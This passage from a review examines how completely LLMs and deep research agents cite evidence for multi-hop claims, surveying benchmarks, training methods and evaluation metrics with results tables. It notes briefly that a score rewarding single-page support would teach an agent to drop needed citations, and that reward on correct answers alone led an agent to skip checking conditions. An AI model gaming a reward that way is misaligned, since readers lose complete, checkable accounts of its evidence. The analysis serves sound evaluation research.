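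The REVEAL dataset labels these two checks separately. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, an answer states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The conclusion follows, although the figure for Texas is wrong. Of the model-written answers they collected, 77.3% had at least one step without full support in the retrieved paragraphs, and 18.5% had a faulty inference.

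Checking answers one step at a time also worked better than judging the whole answer at once. When judging whole answers, GPT-3 scored 35.6 out of 100 at telling sound answers from unsound ones, and PaLM 2 scored 61.9. Judging each step separately and combining the results raised these scores to 71.9 and 76.4. Both models are old, and nearly all the improvement came from rejecting unsound answers, while they remained poor at recognizing sound ones.

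### Asking for the steps first

*Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models* (Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether splitting an answer helps a model find the answer's sources. GPT-4.1 mini received the documents, a question and a finished answer. One prompt asked for the supporting sentences directly. The other told the model to break the answer into units that a single sentence could support and quote a sentence for each. Both let the model reason before replying. The table gives the F1 between the quoted sentences and the gold ones.

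| Dataset | Citing directly | Splitting first |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.696 | 0.802 |
| HotpotQA | 0.608 | 0.751 |
| Verifiability (answers from search engines) | 0.272 | 0.402 |
| Qasper (questions about research papers) | 0.491 | 0.478 |

The paper attributes these differences solely to the splitting, but the second prompt also told the model to write down the bridge entity. Suppose the question is who wrote the famous 1925 novel narrated by Nick Carraway, and the answer is F. Scott Fitzgerald. The prompt explained that the units should name *The Great Gatsby*, even though the question and answer don't. The direct prompt had no such advice, and that difference may account for part of the gain on the two multi-hop datasets.

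The same instructions helped some larger models much less. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.979 but a recall of only 0.236. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were nearly as precise, with recalls of 0.351 and 0.428. Most MuSiQue questions have two hops, so citing even one correct sentence per question would normally give a recall above 0.236. GPT-4o probably often returned no usable citation, possibly because the researchers discarded any quotation that did not match the text word for word.

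MuSiQue labels whole paragraphs, so a language model chose the gold sentences for this experiment, with instructions to take at least one from each paragraph. The scores therefore measure agreement with another model's selection.

Reasoning before citing may also matter less when a system cites whole documents. In *CoTAR* (Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 picked out relevant material before answering questions that were not specifically multi-hop. At best, its average citation score rose from 77.8 to 81.9 when it cited short phrases and from 75.8 to 79.1 when it cited sentence by sentence. When it cited passages for the answer as a whole, even the best result was a drop from 68.3 to 67.7.

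### Rewarding the missing citation

Balasubramaniam and colleagues then trained smaller models to split answers into units, a method they call DecompTune. They assembled about 90,000 examples, mostly from existing question sets, and had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model write the units for each answer. They gave this model only the gold evidence, so it had to match units to known sources but didn't have to find the sources.

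Training had two stages. In the first, a model learned to imitate the written reasoning, units and citations. In the second, it produced its own, and the researchers rewarded it for following the format, for quoting text that was really in the documents, and for choosing the right sentences. If *C* is the set of cited sentences and *G* is the gold set, the last reward is

|*C* ∩ *G*| / ((1 − α)|*C*| + α|*G*|)

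With α = 0.5, this is ordinary F1. The researchers used α = 0.75, which penalizes a missing citation more than an unnecessary one. Suppose the gold set is documents 2 and 4 from the Kinshasa example, each treated as one sentence.

| Citations | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Document 4 only | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Documents 2 and 4, plus an irrelevant one | 0.80 | 0.89 |

This discourages a model from citing only the document that contains the answer. The results on MuSiQue for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were as follows.

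| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, splitting and citing in separate requests | 0.869 | 0.393 | 0.542 |
| After imitation only | 0.848 | 0.273 | 0.414 |
| After rewards with α = 0.5 | 0.904 | 0.709 | 0.795 |
| After rewards with α = 0.75 | 0.885 | 0.716 | 0.792 |

Imitating good decompositions did not make the citations more complete. Recall rose only when training rewarded the model for matching the gold set, and weighting recall more heavily made almost no difference here. The weighting mattered more on Qasper, where it raised recall from 0.351 to 0.468 but lowered precision from 0.564 to 0.455. The trained model nearly matched GPT-4.1 mini on MuSiQue and beat it on HotpotQA, with an F1 of 0.825.

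It is unclear how much of this is due to splitting, because the paper has no model that received the same rewards without splitting. The test questions also come from the same datasets as the training questions, so the model may partly have learned what gold sentences look like. That may have been easier than usual, because a language model had padded the short Wikipedia paragraphs to at least 500 words, and the gold sentences always came from the original text.

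GPT-4.1 also judged how well each answer's citations, taken together, supported it, giving 1 for full support and 0.5 for partial support. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.583 on MuSiQue, so at most 58% of its answers had full support by this measure.

Even with a perfect set of units, readers must make the last inference themselves. In the paper's main example, the question is whether the directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model gives two units, each with a quotation, stating that Derrickson is an American director and that Wood is an American filmmaker. It concludes in its reasoning that they share a nationality, but that conclusion has no unit or citation. This is harmless for a comparison this simple, but longer chains of reasoning have more steps that could be wrong.

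### Supported steps that do not connect

An answer can cite a good source at every step and still not prove its conclusion. *LOGICSCORE* (Yan, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a question asking who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The answer says that Steve Stevens played the guitar, that he released an album called *Atomic Playboys*, that Warner Bros. Records is in Burbank, and that the label is a subsidiary of Warner Music Group. It concludes that the owner is Warner Music Group. The citation precision is 0.9, but nothing in the answer connects Stevens or his album to Warner Bros. Records.

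LogicScore looks for such gaps by working backward through the answer:

1. A language model rewrites the answer as a list of short statements.
2. The procedure picks a statement that contains the gold answer and has a language model turn it into a triple.
3. The other entity in the triple becomes the link, and the procedure looks for another statement that mentions it. This step repeats with each new link.
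4. Completeness is 1 if the search reaches a statement that mentions the entity in the question. It is 0 if the search runs out of statements first.

If Warner Music Group is the gold answer in the example, the search starts there, moves to Warner Bros. Records and then to Burbank, and stops. It never reaches Stevens or *Top Gun*, so Completeness is 0.

Yan and colleagues ran this test on more than 20 models. Each model had all the evidence it needed, mixed with distractors. The table gives the average Completeness for some of the models.

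| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 72.61% | 81.00% | 60.11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.65% | 85.78% | 59.21% |
| Claude 4.5 | 78.33% | 85.86% | 63.88% |
| SelfCite, a small Llama model trained to cite | 66.74% | 66.47% | 35.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.94% | 60.22% | 28.55% |

On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.4% on two-hop questions to 42.5% on four-hop ones. Training the small model to cite helped only a little on this dataset. One of its answers stated that a "person" belonged to The Bruce Lee Band and that Mike Park ran Asian Man Records, without identifying the person as Mike Park.

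LogicScore also measures Conciseness and Determinateness. Conciseness is the share of statements that are needed for the connected path. Determinateness tests whether a language model that reads only the long answer reaches the same short answer. In the *Top Gun* example, the model replied "James Conkling", whom the long answer mentions as a founder. But GPT-5.1's Determinateness on MuSiQue was 87.8%, far above its Completeness. Apparently, a model can often reach the intended conclusion from a long answer that does not connect the facts, and a human reader might guess it too.

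### What a Completeness of 60% means

The search starts from the gold answer, so a response that never mentions it scores zero, however sound its reasoning. The scores therefore do not show that 40% of GPT-5.1's correct answers on MuSiQue have a broken chain. For example, one question asks where the employer of the astronaut Ulrich Walter has its headquarters, and the gold answer is Cologne. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about Walter's research posts at a laboratory near Chicago and at Berkeley, so it failed to give the correct answer rather than omitting a link in the chain.

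Isolating broken chains would require scoring only the correct answers. If, for example, GPT-5.1 answered 80% of the questions correctly and every complete chain belonged to a correct answer, then 60 of every 80 correct answers would have a complete chain, and a quarter would not.

Completeness also tests whether the statements share names, not whether they support the conclusion. GPT-4o's answer about Walter was correct and scored perfectly on two automatic checks of its facts and citations. It stated that Walter trained at the German Aerospace Center, that the center is known as DLR, and that DLR has a control center in Cologne. These statements don't show that DLR employed him or has its headquarters in Cologne.

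Yan and colleagues classify this chain as broken, but a search for shared names could easily connect Walter to the center, the center to DLR and DLR to Cologne. The outcome depends on the triple that a language model extracts from the last statement. The path is complete if the triple links DLR to Cologne, but it may break if the triple links the control center to Cologne. In that case, the test would correctly reject the answer, though for an incidental reason. The test could also accept the false Springfield chain, because both statements contain the same name.

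Other reasoning chains are incomplete only for a reader who lacks common knowledge. When asked for the famous bridge in a composer's birthplace, DeepSeek-R1 gave Venice as Vivaldi's birthplace, without a citation, and described the Rialto as the oldest bridge over the Grand Canal. It never stated that the Grand Canal is in Venice. Most readers know this, so whether the omission matters depends on how much knowledge a checker may assume.

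People who checked 100 of the scored answers mostly agreed with the program. For Completeness, the answers they accepted overlapped 94% with those the program accepted. But like the program, they were told to check whether an unbroken path connected the question's entity to the gold answer. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the program finds such paths, but weaker evidence that the paths prove the answers. They also judged the rewriting of answers into statements to be 97% accurate on average and 94% accurate on MuSiQue.

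According to the paper's appendix, each model scored its own answers for Completeness, but a table in the main text names GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. If the models did score themselves, small differences between their scores may reflect how well they extract triples.

The Conciseness scores are low partly because an incomplete answer automatically gets zero. On MuSiQue, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 39.0% for Conciseness and 59.2% for Completeness. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that about two-thirds of the statements in its complete answers were necessary. Some of the others may be useful confirmation. (The paper's text gives 35.11% for this model's Conciseness, but that figure does not appear in its results table.)

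### Catching a bad step before the next one

It may be better to find a broken chain while the model is still writing it. In *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), one model writes one triple at a time, and a second model checks each triple against the passages and the earlier steps. The checker looks first for loops and disconnected steps, then for entities or relations missing from the passages, and then for a wrong relation between the right entities. It also checks whether a chain of sound steps has ended at the wrong answer. When it finds an error, it sends the first model instructions for fixing it.

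Across five models and the three standard benchmarks, a separate checker raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6%. Accuracy improved most on MuSiQue, from 63.9% to 75.6%. When the models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell to 75.2%, and only one of the five improved. The separate checker was a version of Qwen3-8B trained on 11,500 examples, many with deliberately inserted errors. It raised the accuracy of the ordinary Qwen3-8B from 80.6% to 86.3%, so the right training evidently matters more for a checker than a larger model size.

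Checking each step can also reveal a missing document. In a smaller test, Kwon and colleagues removed one gold passage and trained the checker to write a search query when the evidence was insufficient. Accuracy averaged 44.9% with incomplete evidence and 85.8% when the system could add the passages it found.

These results are about answers, not citations. The researchers first removed questions for which they could not build a supported path, which excluded 14.2% of MuSiQue's validation questions and 3.1% of HotpotQA's. Some of these may have been sound questions for which the language model failed to extract the right triples. SAFE accepts a step only if the passages explicitly support its entities and relation. By that rule, sentence 3 of the Kinshasa answer is invalid because no document states it.

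### Should a judge split the claim too?

If splitting an answer into parts helps the writer, it might also help a judge who receives the answer in one piece. The prompts of *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported text, apply the usual rule that a document supports a claim if it supports all of the claim's parts. Nobody seems to have shown when this rule is valid. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when the claim is split.

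Splitting a claim into parts works well when it contains one false detail and several true ones. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a claim lists three effects of a gene called APOE4 on nerve cells. Two are correct, but the third, that it causes certain cells to degenerate, is false. A judge accepted the claim as a whole, but when given the three effects separately, it accepted the first two and rejected the third.

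Judging a claim through its parts has a small or uncertain benefit on average. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialized fact checkers, at two to four times the cost. The six models Srikanth and Rudinger tested did worse with this method. When a model had judged the whole claim correctly, its verdicts on the parts were logically consistent with that judgment 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. When it had judged the whole claim wrongly, they were consistent 41% to 75% of the time. A conflict between the parts and the whole is therefore a useful sign that a verdict needs another look, even if judging by the parts alone is less accurate.

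The evidence also has to match each part of the claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims into parts raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. Splitting made almost no difference there when every part came with the evidence for the whole claim, and on another dataset it lowered F1 by 0.07. This favors answers that cite each step separately, since the writer has already matched the evidence to the parts.

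*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) shows how splitting a text can lose the connection between its parts. It uses texts in which every statement is true but the order suggests a false story. A judge that checks the statements one by one finds no errors, so the paper proposes a score that also checks the order of events. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model list causes, time relations and comparisons before it splits a sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) keeps the parts but scores each piece of evidence against the full claim, to restore the context that the parts lose. For a chain question, splitting needs to preserve the bridge entity, because it connects the steps.

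Splitting an answer also does not reveal what it leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this by giving judges a reference answer and a shorter answer with half of the required information. The answers came from ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions. The table shows how often each judge identified the shorter answer as incomplete.

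| Instruction to the judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the answer's claims and check each one | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Judge the answer as a whole | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| List the reference's claims and look for each one | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

The judges who split the answer into claims could confirm every claim and still miss what the answer left out. On questions about common misconceptions, where the problem was a false statement rather than an omission, splitting the answer worked at least as well as judging it whole.

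The best method also depends on whether the standard accepts incomplete answers. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers and accepted several that were correct but incomplete. Against those labels, splitting the answer performed best by a small margin and splitting the reference performed worst. The strict standard is the right one for citations because readers need to know when a premise is missing.

Zhang's judges compared answers with reference answers, not cited documents, but the same approach could work for citations. A judge would use the question to list the facts that any answer must establish, then look for a source for each: which city is the capital of the DR Congo, whether a coup took place there, and when. Document 4 alone would fail because it doesn't establish the first fact. However, the judge would have no reference answer to help it make the list, so if it misread the question,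 it would look for the wrong facts.

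## What changes when an agent searches the web for the evidence?

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers gave the model its evidence, mixed with some distractors. A research agent has to find the evidence itself. Its language model chooses a search, reads the results, decides what to look for next, and finally writes an answer or a long report with citations. The "deep research" modes of commercial assistants work this way.

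Models answer far fewer hard questions correctly when they have to search for the evidence. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 difficult web questions along with all the labeled evidence, and it answered 93.5% correctly. When it had to search about 100,000 documents for that evidence, it answered 35.4% correctly.

A long search also returns more text than a model can easily work with, so many systems condense pages into notes and write the report from the notes. One sentence of the report may combine information from several pages, and the system has to keep each citation with the claim it supports through every rewrite.

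### How an agent can lose the page about the capital

Suppose an agent receives the Kinshasa question and divides the work among a searcher, a researcher and an orchestrator, as many systems do.

1. The searcher finds document 2, which names Kinshasa as the capital, and then document 4, which reports the coup.
2. The researcher writes a note: "A coup took place in Kinshasa, the capital, on 28 March 2004." It cites only document 4, where it found the date.
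3. The orchestrator writes in the report that a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo on that date, and copies the citation to document 4.

The orchestrator's sentence matches the note and keeps the note's only citation. Document 2 disappeared a step earlier, and an orchestrator that receives only notes has no record of it.

The loss can also happen when a model can produce the capital from its training and skips the first search, which leaves no page to cite. Or the researcher may write two correctly cited notes, and the orchestrator then merges them into one sentence with one citation. These failures need different fixes, even though the reader sees the same incomplete citation each time.

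Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found a real case of this kind. A researcher model wrote that the accounting firm PwC US would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The model cited a press release that gives the investment but not the percentage, which came from other pages the model had read but did not cite.

### Which stage makes the mistakes?

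Hirsch and colleagues tested the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the leaderboard of DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks. They used 20 tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per task from each stage of each system. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, compared each sentence only with what that stage had received, in this order:

1. The judge extracts every input passage that supports the sentence. If the passages together do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
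2. It discards passages without citations. If the rest are not enough, the stage relied on uncited input.
3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the error is an uncited output.
4. Otherwise, the judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these are not enough, the sentence has insufficient citations.

This procedure suits joint support because it always evaluates the passages together. Its results matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. The table gives the share of sampled outputs with a mistake.

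| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from a single page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Search summaries | 62.0% (several pages) | 0.9% (one page) | 14.9% (one page) |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | None | 61.6% | None |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Condensing one page caused few mistakes, but mistakes were common in most stages that combined pages. Part of the difference comes from the models, since AI-Q and MS-Agent use weaker ones for the middle stages than for the final report. However, TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and its mistakes still increased at every stage.

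Hirsch and colleagues then traced backward from the sentences in the final reports that lacked adequate citations. Of the sentences that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7% in AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit (citation recall). In AI-Q, 84.7% of the faulty sentences went wrong at the orchestrator, and about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors rather than hallucinations. Because the trace stops at the first fault, a sentence with an orchestrator error is counted only against the orchestrator, even if the researcher's note was also faulty.

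The other systems failed differently. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of internal notes, which a reader can't open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it.

Two simple changes to AI-Q each raised citation recall on 50 tasks from 64.5% to just under 70%. One was an instruction to the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and the other replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the cited pages. The standard errors were about four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The instruction cut uncited sentences from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. Other citation errors must therefore have made up a larger share, perhaps because the orchestrator now gave some of the citations a sentence needed but not all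 of them.

These figures may understate how often the first hop is left without a source. The judge's instructions define full support as support for "most information in the statement", so the judge could rate the sentence about the coup as fully supported even if no cited source shows that Kinshasa is the capital, which is a small part of that sentence. Hirsch and colleagues also give no separate error rate for sentences that need several sources.

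### Does more searching help?

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions from two benchmarks. It checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgments. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time.

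They then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows how often the cited page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 38.0% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 61.2% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22, an average of 42. The share of links that worked and the share of pages that were relevant both stayed above 92% at every depth, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not notice the decline.

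Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Their scoring method may also contribute, because it checks a sentence against one cited page at a time, and an agent that reads more pages can write more sentences that need support from several pages together. The method also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may not be what the writer meant. The published results do not show how much of the decline comes from either rule.

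More searching can still improve the answer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model made about 2 searches per question at its lowest reasoning setting and 24 at its highest, and its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%. Longer reasoning probably accounts for some of this gain. The two results are compatible because an agent can answer more questions correctly while also writing more sentences that the cited pages don't support.

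Some citations link to pages that appear never to have existed. To find them, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked for dead links with no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. These made up 10.7% of links from two deep research agents and 4.8% from eight models with ordinary search, all from 2025 or earlier. But the rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's, so deep research agents do not necessarily produce many invented links.

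### One page at a time or all together?

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) also scores each cited page separately. A page gets 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support, and a report's score is the average over all pairs of claim and page. This is how the rule treats the Kinshasa claim.

| Pages cited | Average when judged separately | Verdict when judged together |
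|---|---|---|
| Document 4 | 0 | Incomplete |
| Documents 2 and 4 | 0, or −0.5 if the judge sees no support in document 2 | Complete |
| One page that states everything | 1 | Complete |

Adding the missing citation never raises the score and may lower it, so an agent trained on this score would learn to leave document 2 out. Fan and colleagues also report that 55% to 71% of pairs had full support, depending on which of four commercial systems produced them. Some of the remaining pairs may be parts of complete evidence sets, but the results don't report those pairs separately.

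The same problem affects *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which checked 4,649 citations in answers to biomedical research questions. It rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A partly supporting paper could be one of two cited papers that together support the claim, or it could be the only paper cited for a claim that needs two.

Other evaluations judge the citations together, but this works only if the judge sees the relevant text. *InsightRAG* (2026) checks whether all the citations together support a claim, but according to its instructions, the judge usually sees only a title, link or similar details for each paper. *AstaBench* (2025) uses quotations when it has them, and otherwise accepts a paper whose title suggests it is relevant. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a small model first summarizes the cited pages to save money.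 If the summary omits the sentence that names the capital, the judge will reject a complete set of citations.

The instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) fit joint support better: "Joint evidence may support a claim, but do not infer missing premises." The judge reads passages from the sources and rates the report's own citations separately from whether the claim is true, so extra sources found during checking can't make up for a citation the report left out.

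These checks miss claims that have no citation. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are often claims the agent put together from several documents. Checking them against the wider literature is hard even for specialists. PhD-level experts working alone correctly judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims from reports in their own fields.

### Scoring citations when the evidence is known

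Chen and colleagues' benchmark avoids some of these problems because it lists the evidence documents for each of its 830 questions, an average of 6.1 per question. Annotators checked that the documents support every clue in the question and together allow a person to answer it. The table gives results for agents using the best search model tested.

| Agent's model | Correct answers | Evidence retrieved | Evidence cited | Citations that are evidence |
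|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 79.0% | 62.3% | 83.4% |
| o3 | 63.5% | 73.2% | 56.2% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1% | 50.8% | 42.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 28.2% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 failed to retrieve 21% of the evidence, and it retrieved but did not cite about another 17%. The search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, so it may have left out the useful part of those uncited documents.

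The gap between retrieved and cited evidence is less reliable for models that often cited nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently cited 41.5% of the evidence after retrieving only 35.3%, which is impossible if both averages cover the same questions. The citation scores presumably leave out answers without citations, which made up 2% of GPT-5's answers and 41% of Gemini's.

Chen and colleagues include incorrect answers in these citation scores, so the scores mix citation failures with response failures. They also score the citations of the whole answer, not of each claim.

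In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test that looks only at correct answers. They trained three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen agent and selected questions that all three could solve from BrowseComp, the benchmark behind BrowseComp-Plus. A language model split each question into an average of 10.1 single-hop statements. A judge then counted how many statements the answer filled in with names, how many of those were supported by the cited pages when read together, and how many of the supported statements connected to the answer.

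| Training | Filled in | Also supported | Also connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good examples | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Then rewarding correct answers | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Then rewarding correct answers and connected evidence | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Even the best version of the agent gave connected, cited support for only about half of the statements behind its correct answers. Rewarding only correct answers made the evidence less complete, apparently because the agent learned to answer from the last few hops without checking the other conditions. Rewarding the evidence as well improved both the citations and the accuracy, which rose from 18.9% to 24.8% on BrowseComp.

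These counts don't separate statements by how many pages they need, so they don't show whether agents cite less completely when one claim needs several. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on a newer version of BrowseComp-Plus, in which agents search 553 million documents and every question has verified evidence for each hop. Researchers could use labels for each hop to compare claims that need one source with claims that need several. None of the agent studies cited here makes that comparison.
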